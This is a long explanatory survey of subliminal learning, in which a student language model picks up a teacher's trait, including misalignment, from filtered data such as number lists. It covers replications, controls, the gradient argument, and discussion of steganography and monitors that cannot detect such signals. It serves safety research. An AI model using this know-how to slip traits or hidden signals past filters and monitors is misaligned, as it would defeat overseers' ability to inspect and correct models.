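# Covert information transfer between language models and subliminal learning

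## What covert transfer is and how models come to learn from one another

Covert transfer occurs when one language model's output changes another model in a way that the output's readable content does not reveal. The best-studied case is subliminal learning, in which a "student" model picks up a trait of a "teacher" model by training on teacher-written text unrelated to that trait. In the best-known example, the teacher is told to love owls and writes only lists of numbers. A student trained on those lists names the owl as its favourite animal far more often than a student whose teacher had no favourite.

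The effect matters because developers now train many models on text that other models wrote, and check that text mainly for its form and meaning. It is less clear how far the concern extends, because most of the evidence comes from small models with publicly available weights and from traits that researchers planted deliberately.

### Tokens, probabilities and fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, write the probability of option i, whose logit is z_i, as

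q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T, the temperature, is normally 1, and a higher value spreads the probability more evenly. To produce text, the software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. After "378, 232, 489," a great many numbers would do equally well, and the model gives each of them some probability. A reader sees only the one that the software drew.

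The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers (usually billions of them) that training adjusts. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text and then fine-tune it, which means that they continue the training on a smaller dataset chosen for some purpose. For a prompt x and a response y, fine-tuning adjusts the weights so as to raise

Σ_t log P(y_t | x, y_<t)

which is the log-probability of each response token y_t, given the prompt and the response tokens before it. In the owl example the response tokens are digits and commas. Nothing in this objective mentions animals.

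In research on subliminal learning, "base model" means the starting weights from which the teacher and the student are made. This is frequently a finished chat model, though elsewhere the term often means a model that has had no fine-tuning. A system prompt is a standing instruction placed before a conversation, which changes what the model writes without changing its weights. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, made a cat-loving teacher with a system prompt that begins "You love cats. You think about cats all the time." Before the student's training starts, a teacher made this way has the same weights as its student and differs only in having the system prompt.

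### Why developers train models on the output of other models

Developers train models on text from other models partly because the supply of human text is limited. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a projection that training language models will use up the stock of public human text in about 2028. Model-written text is also cheaper than text from paid annotators, and developers can specify its style, difficulty and range of topics. They prompt models for instructions, dialogues, worked reasoning and sometimes entire training corpora. Self-Instruct, a well-known method, starts from a small set of human-written instructions and has a strong model invent new tasks and answers from them. Such material is usually called synthetic data, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines as any training data produced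 by another AI system.

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a particular teacher model. The teacher is normally the stronger model, and the developer wants a smaller one that is cheaper to run but keeps most of the teacher's ability. Hinton and colleagues, who named the method, trained the student on the teacher's whole set of probabilities, because the probabilities of wrong answers also carry information. For example, an image classifier may give a picture of a car a very low probability of being a garbage truck and a far lower probability of being a carrot. The ratio between the two shows something about how the classifier generalises.

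"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested the idea on handwritten digits by removing every 3 from the student's training data. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, after the researchers corrected a single setting that made it answer "3" too rarely. It had learned about 3s from the probabilities the teacher assigned to images of other digits. This showed, ten years before the owl experiment, that a teacher's outputs can teach more than the examples appear to contain. The digit result is much less strange, though, because a 2 can look like a 3, while the lists of numbers in the owl experiment have no visible connection to owls.

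Training on full probabilities requires access to the teacher's internals. A developer who can only buy text from a commercial service gets just the sampled tokens, and van Duijn and colleagues show that distillation then reduces to ordinary fine-tuning on what the teacher wrote. Most subliminal learning experiments take this form. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text itself, and training pulls its token probabilities towards the teacher's on that text. Developers use this method because a student trained only on its teacher's writing gets no practice in continuing from its own mistakes. It leaves little for an inspector to examine, since the teacher wrote none of the responses.

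Before using synthetic data, developers remove near-duplicates, incoherent passages and badly formatted answers, and often have a judge model score the rest. A list of random-looking numbers in the right format would pass all of these checks.

### LoRA and the meaning of rank

Fine-tuning every weight of a large model is expensive, so many developers, and most researchers in this field, use a cheaper method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. A neural network consists largely of matrices of weights. LoRA freezes an existing matrix W0 and learns a small correction to it:

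W = W0 + (α/r)BA

If W0 has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Training changes only A and B. The constant α scales the correction. B is initially zero, so the student starts out identical to the base model.

The rank r is much smaller than d or k, and it limits how many independent directions the correction can use. At rank 1, the correction can only add a multiple of one fixed vector to the layer's output, whatever the input; at rank 8, it can combine eight such vectors. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 correction to it is defined by 65,536 numbers. Hu and colleagues found that rank 1 or 2 could be enough to adapt GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, to a new task, although its matrices had as many as 12,288 dimensions.

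LoRA rank usually just affects how much compute training takes and how good the result is. Its role in subliminal learning is disputed, because Nief and colleagues argue that the effect appears only within a certain range of ranks and is a by-product of LoRA itself.

### The parts of a covert transfer

*Covert Influence Between Language Models*, by Shah, Chooi and colleagues, divides covert transfer into four parts, and this division applies well beyond the owl example. A source model has a trait. The carrier is the material that passes from the source to a receiving model, which trains on it or simply reads it. An inspector, either a person or another model, examines the carrier and finds nothing in it that would predict the change in the receiver.

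In the owl example, the researcher creates a teacher by giving a base model a system prompt about loving owls. The researcher asks the teacher to continue short lists of numbers and discards every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. The researcher then fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model, without the system prompt, on the remaining lists. This copy is the student, and the researcher asks it many questions such as "What is your favourite animal?" Under the definition in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), subliminal learning has occurred if the student has become more likely to show the teacher's trait, even if it does not answer "owl" every time.

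Whether a trait can be detected in the numbers depends partly on who inspects them and how. Some numbers carry meaning, so in a version of the experiment with a malicious teacher, the researchers removed those with known associations, such as 666 and 911. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* reports that Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that meaningful references to the traits had survived the filtering. Alex Cloud, who led the original study, replied that even the model that wrote the numbers could not distinguish those linked to a trait from the others better than chance. His reply answers the concern about recognisable references well, but someone with better tools might still detect the trait, for example by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the same numbers with and without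 the owl prompt.

### Four phenomena that are easy to confuse

In subliminal learning, the connection between the carrier and the trait seems to exist only inside the models. Nothing outside them links the number 412 to owls. Any link would lie in one particular set of weights, so there is no reason to expect it in a model with different weights. This fits the finding that the effect occurs mainly between models that share a base model.

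Suppose instead that the owl-loving teacher answers ordinary questions, and a filter removes every answer that mentions an owl. The remaining answers might still mention forests, night and silence slightly more often than usual. A careful reader could in principle notice this, and a student from a different base model could pick up the same tendency, because the associations are part of the language rather than specific to one model's weights. Fabien Roger proposed the name "subtle generalisation" for this effect in a comment on the online post *subliminal learning across models*. Roger wanted to reserve "subliminal learning" for "the thing that doesn't transfer across models", and found subliminal learning more troubling because a monitor built on another model might never be able to detect it.

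The boundary is not sharp. People in that discussion disagreed about whether a fondness for the colour gold is a recognisable hint of Catholicism. Usage also varies. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) treats transfer between different models as a form of subliminal learning that can happen when the teacher's prompts cover a wide range of subjects.

Involuntary leakage doesn't require training. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word and asked them to write a short story without mentioning or hinting at it. The word never appeared in the stories, but it influenced their settings and images often enough for a second model to match word and story. When the secret was "violin", one story described an elegant stringed instrument of glowing wood. The stories leak a fact about the writer's instructions, which another model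 can learn by reading them, without any change to its weights. Training the owl student, by contrast, changes both its weights and its preference.

Steganography is the old practice of hiding a message in something that looks innocent. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) traces the classical setup to Gustavus Simmons, who in 1984 described prisoners planning an escape through messages that a warden reads. The sender hides the plan on purpose, the receiver knows how to decode it, and the warden should be unable to tell that the messages hide anything.

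Subliminal learning would look like this to the warden, but the owl teacher and its student have no agreed code, and nobody has asked the teacher to hide anything. Training adjusts the student's weights to predict the teacher's numbers, and this also gives the student a liking for owls without it decoding anything. The student usually acquires a disposition of this kind rather than a message such as a date or a plan. However, *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) also reports the transfer of part of a skill, counting letters, and part of a hidden rule, answering in French when a prompt contains a woman's name.

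A person, or conceivably a model, could also use covert transfer deliberately by choosing carriers for their hidden effect. Shah and colleagues simulated such a sender by scoring texts and keeping the most influential ones. They say current models do not appear able to make that selection unaided as they write.

### A short chronology

Cloud and seven colleagues released their study as a preprint in July 2025, and Nature published it in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. The journal's press release, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (Nature Asia, 2026), noted that the traits were simplistic and the mechanism was unclear, two limits the researchers had stressed.

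Follow-up work began within months, much of it on the mechanism. The original study got its most reliable results with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, which outsiders can fine-tune only through a commercial service that does not disclose its training procedure. Researchers who wanted to study the student's internal workings therefore turned to open-weight models, chiefly Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma, often with 4 to 14 billion weights. By the autumn of 2026, research had extended beyond text written by a teacher. In October, *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reported that a trait could pass to a student through a judge model's scores alone, even though the student trained only on its own writing. In November, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) examined transfer between different kinds of data, which earlier work had not studied.

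## The teacher and student experiment and its replications

Almost all research on subliminal learning uses the procedure that Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025, with small variations. Outsiders can no longer repeat the main experiments, because the experiments used a service for fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models that has been discontinued. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) of the University of Zurich reran the original code on smaller models with public weights. Their study is the fullest outside check, and this section uses its settings to describe the procedure.

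### How the experiment works

The researcher first gives the teacher a trait, usually with a system prompt, as in the owl example, though fine-tuning also works. Cloud and colleagues used both methods, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* notes. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) later reported transfer from a fine-tuned teacher in an open-weight model.

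The teacher then receives a few random numbers and a request to continue them with up to ten more. The wording and the starting numbers vary, which gives about 640,000 possible prompts according to Nief and colleagues. The Zurich team collected 30,000 replies from each teacher.

The filter also rejects replies that are too long. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* reports that when a Qwen model was asked for exactly ten two-digit numbers, about a fifth of its replies failed the check. The Zurich team kept 10,000 of the remaining replies per teacher, so each student trained on the same number of examples, with at most 100,000 numbers in total.

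The researcher fine-tunes the student for three passes over the prompts and replies, with rank-8 LoRA. The researcher then asks the student 50 differently worded questions about its favourite animal, 100 times each, and counts how many of the 5,000 answers name the teacher's animal.

### What the controls rule out

Training on lists of numbers might make a student name pandas more often than the base model did, whichever model generated the numbers, so an increase alone doesn't show that the student learned this from the teacher. The standard control is therefore a second student, trained in the same way on numbers from a teacher without the trait. Blank and colleagues gave this teacher a neutral system prompt, which also rules out the possibility that any system prompt would affect the numbers in the same way.

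Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, checked whether training made the word "owl" more likely everywhere, which would raise the score without giving the student anything like a preference. They also measured the animal's probability after arithmetic and general-knowledge prompts, where an animal would be out of place, and it rose much less there than after questions about preferences.

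Another control uses a student from a different base model, which should also pick up the trait if the numbers contain a recognisable hint about owls. Brodsky reports in *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, an article for IBM, that numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher passed the trait to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but had no effect on Qwen2.5. Cloud told Brodsky that the effect occurs only when the teacher and student share a base model.

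That now looks too strong. Tang and colleagues found transfer through numbers between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures, though it was much weaker. They counted how many students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did. In Pythia, a family of small research models, 97% of students passed this test when teacher and student shared a base model, and the median gain among those that passed was 35 percentage points. When the two differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% passed, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Most of these models had only 160 million weights and no training as chat assistants, and the strongest transfer between different models often came after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability. The control still supports the view that most of the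 effect depends on a shared base model, but a weak result in a second model no longer counts against subliminal learning.

The Zurich team also searched the numbers directly, training a simple logistic regression classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from a neutral teacher's. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Both teachers favoured the same numbers, mostly ones with consecutive digits such as 123 and 678. This makes an obvious difference between the lists unlikely, at least for pandas, but a small one that a simple classifier misses could still add up over thousands of examples.

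Cloud and colleagues also tested for such a difference by shuffling the numbers across all of a teacher's replies, which keeps the frequency of each number but destroys the order. According to Tang and colleagues, this sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, which suggested that the trait was carried by the order of the numbers rather than their frequency. Tang and colleagues' own results differ, and they vary between models. When they built artificial lists that matched only the teacher's number frequencies, Pythia students still acquired 40 to 92% of the usual effect, while students from another small family, OLMo, acquired 5 to 36%.

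None of these controls shows what the student has acquired. A teacher prompted to love cats is also prompted to focus on cats, and most experiments cannot separate the two effects. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* reports a test with teachers whose system prompt said that they hated the animal or colour being tested. Students of cat-hating teachers named a cat as an animal they love in 39% of answers, against 42% for students of cat-loving teachers and 8% for the original model. When asked which animal they hate, two of the three students of cat-hating teachers almost never named a cat, while the third did so in 60% of answers. The teacher's attitude mattered much more for the colour crimson, which students named as a favourite in 65% of answers when the teacher loved it and 3% when the teacher hated it. For cats, at least, the students seem to have picked up the topic of the system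 prompt more than the attitude in it, so a rise in "cat" answers is weaker evidence of a transferred preference than it first appears.

### What the original study found

Cloud and colleagues reported transfer of both misalignment and preferences for animals and trees. Brodsky writes that transfer occurred through number sequences, code and step-by-step reasoning about maths problems, and persisted even with examples that the researchers had read and judged neutral. Cloud's team also gave a mathematical argument that one small training step on a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights towards the teacher.

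Preferences transferred much less consistently outside OpenAI's models. According to Nief and colleagues, the original study found that only preferences for the cat, penguin, panda and phoenix passed between copies of Qwen2.5-7B. Nief and colleagues got preferences for several more animals to transfer by raising the LoRA rank, but the preference for dolphins still did not.

To test misalignment, the researchers fine-tuned teachers to behave badly, then had them write numbers, code or maths reasoning. In the reasoning experiment, they kept only material that looked correct and harmless. Students of these teachers gave misaligned replies to open-ended questions, while students of well-behaved teachers did not. A Live Science report by Hughes (2026) took its title from one such reply, *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*. The finding drew attention because misalignment, unlike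 a liking for owls, is harmful, and a developer might expect a bad model's output to be safe once the bad content had been filtered out.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, independently tested the transfer of misalignment in Llama, Qwen and OLMo models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They trained each teacher on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as harmful medical advice, which also made it misbehave on other subjects. The teacher then answered harmless prompts on many topics, a judge model removed any reply that looked misaligned, and a student trained on the rest. The judge also scored the student's answers to test questions, counting an answer as misaligned only if it was both harmful and coherent, so that gibberish did not inflate the rate.

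With Llama-3.1-8B, the teachers gave misaligned answers 83.3% of the time on average, compared with 57.6% for their students and 6.7% for the original model. These students had trained on ordinary prose, which may contain faint cues that the judge missed, so some of their misalignment could be subtle generalisation. Students trained on the teachers' maths solutions, which leave less room for such cues, gave misaligned answers 25.6% of the time, although they had about six times as many examples.

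That is still nearly four times the original model's rate, but the original model is not an ideal baseline, because fine-tuning on maths might itself weaken a model's safety training. Askin and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. When they trained misaligned students with a well-behaved teacher, the students became safer with every kind of data, including maths. The misalignment finding therefore has independent support in open-weight models, though the support is considerably stronger for prose than for material unrelated to the trait.

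### The September 2026 replication

The Zurich team tested three models: Qwen2.5-7B, Google's Gemma 3 4B and Mistral's Ministral 8B. They began with ten animals as traits, then added actors and politicians. To avoid choosing only convenient names, they asked the models for their favourites and took two people each from the top, middle and bottom of the list, though they also adjusted the selection by hand for geographical variety. They also added a chess task, in which the teacher continues a real opening instead of a list of numbers. The whole project took about 518 hours of computing on consumer graphics cards, so it should be fairly inexpensive for others to check.

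The central result replicated. In Qwen, the model with the strongest effect, students of teachers that loved eagles, pandas or phoenixes named their teacher's animal more often than control students did, by slightly larger margins than in the original study. But for three of the ten animals (elephants, dogs and tigers), students named their teacher's animal less often than the controls did.

van der Weijden and colleagues measured the size of each effect as a log-odds ratio:

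log [ (p₁ / (1 − p₁)) / (p₀ / (1 − p₀)) ]

where p₁ is the share of answers naming the target after training on the teacher's data, and p₀ is the share for the control student. Zero means no difference. The largest effects came from politicians. Qwen control students named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers, and students of a Trump-loving teacher in about 78%, a log-odds ratio of roughly 8.6. The researchers suggest that the model may represent politically charged figures more distinctively, but they did not test this. The measure also favours names that the control student hardly ever gives, since an animal that is already popular has less room to rise. Still, a move from almost never to more than three answers in four is enormous on any scale.

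Chess moves also carried traits, but more weakly than numbers did, especially in Qwen. Noise may be part of the reason, since the filter checked whether each move was correctly written but not whether it was legal, and even a model with no special prompt rarely produced a fully legal continuation.

In Qwen, transfer grew as the numbers shrank from three digits to two and then to one, for every animal except the panda. The team had expected shorter numbers to weaken the effect, because a teacher choosing among ten digits can express less than one choosing among a thousand numbers. They suggest that the same bias, spread over fewer distinct tokens, gives the student a more concentrated signal. This result means a developer cannot assume that a narrow output format is safe just because each answer holds little information.

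Gemma showed a smaller effect than Qwen, and Ministral showed almost none, for any kind of trait or either task. Some models may resist subliminal learning, or the settings may not have suited Ministral, since the team used the same ones for all three models. The second explanation is plausible because other studies found that the effect depends on how the experiment is set up. Nief and colleagues found that it can appear or vanish depending on the LoRA rank and the system prompt present during training and testing. Blank and colleagues found that a Qwen student had not picked up a preference for peacocks after two passes over the data but had after ten.

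Training also changed how the Qwen students answered. Normally about 99% of Qwen's replies to the animal questions named a single animal, as requested. Among students of animal-loving teachers this fell to about half, and many of the other replies expressed the trait more loosely. On politicians, the base model declined to answer 20 to 25% of the time, and students of politician-loving teachers declined less often. A count of answers that contain a name therefore reflects both a change in favourite and fewer refusals.

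The replication's error bars are too narrow. The team trained five students for each trait, but all five used the same 10,000 replies, so the spread between them shows only how much the result depends on the student's training. Nief and colleagues found that the result depends much more on which set of numbers the teacher produces. A second set from the same panda-loving teacher could have given a noticeably different result. This is a bigger problem for claims about individual animals than for the overall finding, which rests on many traits and agrees with the original.

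### Two ways to be misled

Fine-tuning on almost anything can change a model's stated preferences. The clearest example is the study of 30 colours in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*. Before fine-tuning, Qwen gave blue 88.5% of the probability it assigned to the 30 colours. After 43 of the 471 training steps, the probability of "blue" had fallen for 29 of the 30 students, and the probabilities of most other colours had risen, whichever colour the teacher preferred. A researcher who tested only the student of a teacher that preferred crimson at that point, and compared it with the model before fine-tuning, would have seen the probability of "crimson" rise and could have mistaken this general drift for transfer.

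Training on numbers can change which animal a model names as its favourite even without a teacher. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, did this by training models on uniformly random numbers and choosing which numbers to leave out of the training objective. A changed preference after training on numbers is therefore not in itself evidence that anything passed from a teacher.

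The other danger is that researchers will select which animals or settings to report. Blank and colleagues tried 16 animals on each of three models, and in Qwen the preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs never transferred. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) tested eight new carriers, and with one of them, a text-summarising task, the preference for whales transferred at close to 100% and the preference for giraffes not at all. Depending on which animals a report includes, the effect could look dependable (cats, pandas and whales) or absent (giraffes and raccoons). Researchers can also choose among LoRA ranks, lengths of training and sets of teacher data, and some combination will usually give a good result by chance.

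A neutral teacher only partly addresses the first problem, because it is a single comparison and has its own random variation. It does not address the second problem.

### Comparing every teacher with every answer

A more thorough approach is to fix a list of traits in advance, train one student for each, and test every student on every trait. The results form a table, often called a confusion matrix, with a row for each teacher's trait and a column for each answer. In this invented example, the entries are changes from the base model in percentage points:

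| Teacher loves | Student says "cat" | Student says "owl" | Student says "dragon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | +10 | 0 | +11 |
| Owls | +1 | +7 | +13 |
| Dragons | +1 | +2 | +12 |

The dragon-loving teacher added nothing. Its student gained 12 points over the base model, the largest gain for any of the three animals, but the "dragon" column shows that the other two students gained just as much. The cat and owl preferences did transfer, because each rose far more under its own teacher than under the others. Each student serves as a control for the rest, and traits that fail to transfer stay in the table. Keeping them there protects against selective reporting only if the researcher settles on the list of traits before seeing any results.

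*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* applies this design on a large scale. Its entry for teacher trait z and answer z′ is

SL(z, z′) = average over questions q of log [ p_after(z′ | q) / p_before(z′ | q) ]

where p_before and p_after are the probabilities that the model gives the answer before and after training. The unit is the nat, and a gain of one nat multiplies the probability by about 2.7. To remove general drift, the researchers subtract from each entry the mean of its row and the mean of its column, and then add back the mean of the whole matrix. In the invented table, this turns the gains of 10, 7 and 12 into 5.3, 3.3 and 1.3, so the dragon falls from first place to last. It does not fall to zero because the genuine gains for the cat and owl distort the averages in such a small table. With 30 traits this distortion is slight.

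The study covered 30 cities, 30 animals and 30 colours. It used five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and several carriers, including two-digit numbers, chemical symbols, maths solutions and Python code. This gave 30 combinations of model, carrier and kind of trait, and 900 teacher-student pairs, each sharing a base model.

Transfer was far less exact than the owl example suggests. In 678 of the 900 cases, some other answer gained more probability than the teacher's trait, by more than one nat in 418 of them. The answers that gained were often related to the trait. For example, a teacher told to love emerald could raise the student's probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". The researchers sorted the cities by region, the animals by biological and ecological type, and the colours by hue. In all 30 combinations, other answers in the same group as the teacher's trait gained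 more probability than answers in different groups.

This advantage ranged from 0.03 to 5.84 nats. To check that it was not just due to how the traits happened to be grouped, the researchers randomly reassigned the traits to groups 100,000 times per combination, and the real groups did better than chance in every case. They describe this test as exploratory because they had made the colour groups for display.

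The broad pattern was also similar across models. For cities, the average transfers between regions had a median correlation of 0.72 across pairs of models, compared with 0.32 for transfers between individual cities. Someone who knows how Qwen behaves could therefore make a fair guess about which regions will gain in Llama, but not which cities.

These results mean that the usual way of counting answers can miss transfer as well as exaggerate it. If a student of the emerald-loving teacher answers "green", the standard test counts that as a failure, even though the answer has moved toward the teacher's preference. Researchers who count only the answers models give can also miss small changes in probability. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, yet the matrix for cities in Llama-3.1-8B shows an advantage of 0.63 nats for cities in the teacher's region. That is enough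 to nearly double a city's probability, but an initially rare city would still seldom appear in an answer. The two studies used different traits and settings, so they do not strictly contradict each other.

Large gains in probability need the same caution. For the student of a teacher that loved vermilion, "red" gained 10.9 nats, "scarlet" 6.2 and "vermilion" only 0.2. But red had started much lower than scarlet, so by the end of training scarlet held about 83% of the probability shared among the 30 colours and red 17%. Which trait seems to have won can therefore depend on whether one compares gains or final probabilities. In the three Qwen experiments where the researchers compared both measures, the teacher's own trait lost in most cases by either one.

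At step 43 of training, nearly all the variation in the colour matrix followed a single pattern, the general move away from blue. By the end, students of different teachers had diverged, and the variation was equivalent to almost five independent patterns. In the group of reds, the related answers first rose together and then separated, with vermilion falling behind red and scarlet. A test early in training might therefore detect the right family of colours, and a later test might find that a closely related colour had displaced the teacher's own.

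The researchers then gave teachers two favourite colours at once, using 100 pairs. In half the pairs, the two colours' prompts changed the model's internal activity in similar ways, and in the other half they changed it in opposing ways. In 58% of the opposing pairs, one colour ended above its level in a control student and the other ended below its own control level, compared with 22% of the similar pairs. Each result here and in the main matrix comes from a single training run, so the overall proportions are more reliable than the result for any one colour.

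## Why imitating a teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher

A teacher's preference for owls and its choice of numbers come from the same weights, so fine-tuning that changes the preference will usually shift the numbers a little too. A student with the same starting weights as the teacher can imitate the shifted numbers most directly by changing in a similar way. This intuition underlies Cloud and colleagues' theorem about one small training step. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* notes that the theorem holds whatever the training data. However, it covers only the student's first step, and it concerns the student's weights rather than its behaviour.

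### One small step

The theorem assumes plain gradient descent, which works out how the error would change with each weight and then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error fastest. Let θ0 be the list of the base model's weights and θ0 + δ the teacher's weights, so that δ is the change that gave the teacher its trait. The student starts at θ0. For a fixed set of training inputs, let f(θ) be the outputs of a model with weights θ. The Jacobian J is a table showing how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly, starting from θ0. Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, derive the result for squared error in essentially this way. If δ is small, then

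f(θ0 + δ) ≈ f(θ0) + Jδ

so the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by Jδ. The student trains to reduce half the squared difference,

L(θ) = ½ ‖f(θ) − f(θ0 + δ)‖²

and at θ0 the direction that lowers this fastest is

Δ = JᵀJδ

The inner product of Δ and δ shows whether this direction leans towards the teacher. It is positive when the two are less than 90 degrees apart, and here

⟨Δ, δ⟩ = δᵀJᵀJδ = ‖Jδ‖²

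The product is a squared length, so it is never negative. It is zero only when Jδ = 0, which means that the teacher's change did not affect its outputs on these inputs, so the student had nothing to imitate. The inputs affect J, but the argument holds even if they are unrelated to the trait.

If a model has two weights and one output, with J = (1, 2) and δ = (3, −1), the teacher's output changes by 1×3 + 2×(−1) = 1. The student's direction is therefore Δ = (1, 2), and ⟨Δ, δ⟩ = 1×3 + 2×(−1) = 1. Because this inner product is positive, the student's overall direction is still towards the teacher, even though the student raises its second weight and the teacher lowered its own.

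The step has to be small, because moving the student by the whole of Δ would increase its squared distance from the teacher from 10 to 13. A fifth of that step reduces the squared distance to 9.8 and makes the student's output on this input match the teacher's exactly. The student then has nothing more to learn from this input, although its weights are almost as far from the teacher's as at the start.

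Language models train on probabilities rather than squared error, but this changes little. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) gives the corresponding direction as JᵀHJδ, where H is a matrix that depends on the model's probabilities and cannot make the inner product negative. When the student trains on sampled tokens instead of the full probabilities, the result holds on average over many samples.

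### What the theorem leaves open

Suppose the trait concerns a different input, on which the Jacobian is (0, 1). The teacher's output on this input changed by −1. The student's step Δ = (1, 2) changes its output by +2, and the smaller step that matched the teacher on the training input still changes it by +0.4. In both cases the student moves towards the teacher in weight space, but its output on the input that concerns the trait moves away from the teacher's.

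A trait is more likely to transfer when it is what the teacher was trained on. If the teacher had taken one step to lower its output on the second input alone, δ would be (0, −1). Then Jδ = −2 and Δ = (−2, −4), so the student's output on that input would also fall. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. If the teacher took a single gradient step on a task, the student's first step moves its answers on that task in the teacher's direction or leaves them unchanged. A real teacher takes many steps on many examples, and the theorem then covers its overall movement, not each thing it learned along the way.

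In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) found a case where the trait mostly failed to pass to the student. They mainly studied simulated quantum networks, but also tested ordinary networks for comparison. They trained a base network to recognise handwritten digits and clothing, then trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals while still training it to recognise digits correctly. The student started as a copy of the base network and was trained only to match the teacher's digit outputs on digit images. With small convolutional networks, a standard design for images, almost none of the confusion passed to the student. With a narrow fully connected network, the student made the swap at 41% of the teacher's rate.

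Zhang and Chen also calculated how much of the relevant change in the teacher's weights could be recovered from its digit outputs, with 1 meaning all of it. The convolutional networks scored about 0 and the narrow network scored 0.11. The two-weight example would score −0.4, because the change the student can recover is in the wrong direction.

The derivation relies on the student and teacher starting from the same weights, so that a single Jacobian describes both models and the gap between their outputs equals Jδ. If the student started from different weights, the gap would mostly reflect unrelated differences between the models. The student could still learn to imitate the teacher, but there would be no reason for its weights to move along δ.

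Strictly speaking, the theorem does not cover the best-known version of the owl experiment, in which the teacher gets its trait from a system prompt. That teacher has the same weights as the student, so δ is zero. Applying the theorem requires assuming that the prompt changes the teacher's outputs roughly as some small change in its weights would.

### From one step to hundreds

After the first training step, the student is no longer at θ0 and its Jacobian has changed, so a claim about the cumulative effect of many steps needs evidence from complete training runs. Most of this evidence comes from a small experiment with handwritten digits that Cloud and colleagues designed alongside their work on language models.

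The network takes a 28-by-28-pixel image and passes it through hidden layers to ten class outputs, one for each digit, and a few auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trains on labelled digits through the class outputs alone. The student starts with the same random weights as the teacher did and trains only to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on images of random noise, so it never receives a digit or a label. Researchers then test the student on real digits using its class outputs, which have had no training, and compare its accuracy with the roughly 10% expected from guessing.

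Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, ran this experiment 100 times with three auxiliary outputs. The students classified 55.3% of digits correctly on average, with single runs ranging from 26% to 76%. At each of roughly 300 training steps, the researchers compared the direction that improved imitation with the direction that would have improved digit recognition. The two directions agreed on 78% of steps, but only weakly. Their average cosine was 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Two random directions in a network with about 270,000 weights would typically have a cosine of around 0.002 in size, and it would be negative as often as positive.

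Kitkana and Arora then tested whether this slight alignment was responsible for the transfer. Whenever the two directions agreed, they removed the part of the update that would have improved digit recognition. The students imitated the auxiliary outputs as well as before, but their accuracy on digits fell to 10.1%. This is good evidence that many tiny alignments together produce the skill. However, the intervention left in place the updates that made digit recognition worse, and those may account for some of the fall.

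Li and colleagues offer an explanation for why weak alignment accumulates. They split each update into one part that never pushes the wrong way and two parts that vary, one because the Jacobian changes and the other because of the teacher's other training examples. If the varying parts behave like random noise, they cancel over many steps and the first part remains. This cancellation is an assumption, but the small, mostly positive alignments in their digit runs are consistent with it.

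In this experiment, the direction of the student's first update was a good predictor of its final accuracy. Before training any student, Madl computed the cosine between the student's first update and δ for 54 kinds of noise. The rank correlation between this cosine and the student's final accuracy was about 0.95, while the size of the update was not a useful predictor. For very fine-grained noise, the cosine implied an accuracy of 81.5% and the student reached 82.5%, although Madl had expected little transfer because digits are made of smooth strokes. When Madl blended two kinds of noise to raise the cosine from 0.012 to 0.042, accuracy rose from 12% to 54%.

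The approximation weakens as the teacher moves further from the starting point. Madl found that the cosine between the student's actual first update and JᵀJδ fell from 0.98 to 0.87 as δ grew. As Zhang and Chen raised the teacher's learning rate, their students first became more accurate, because the teacher had learned more, then less accurate, because the teacher had moved too far.

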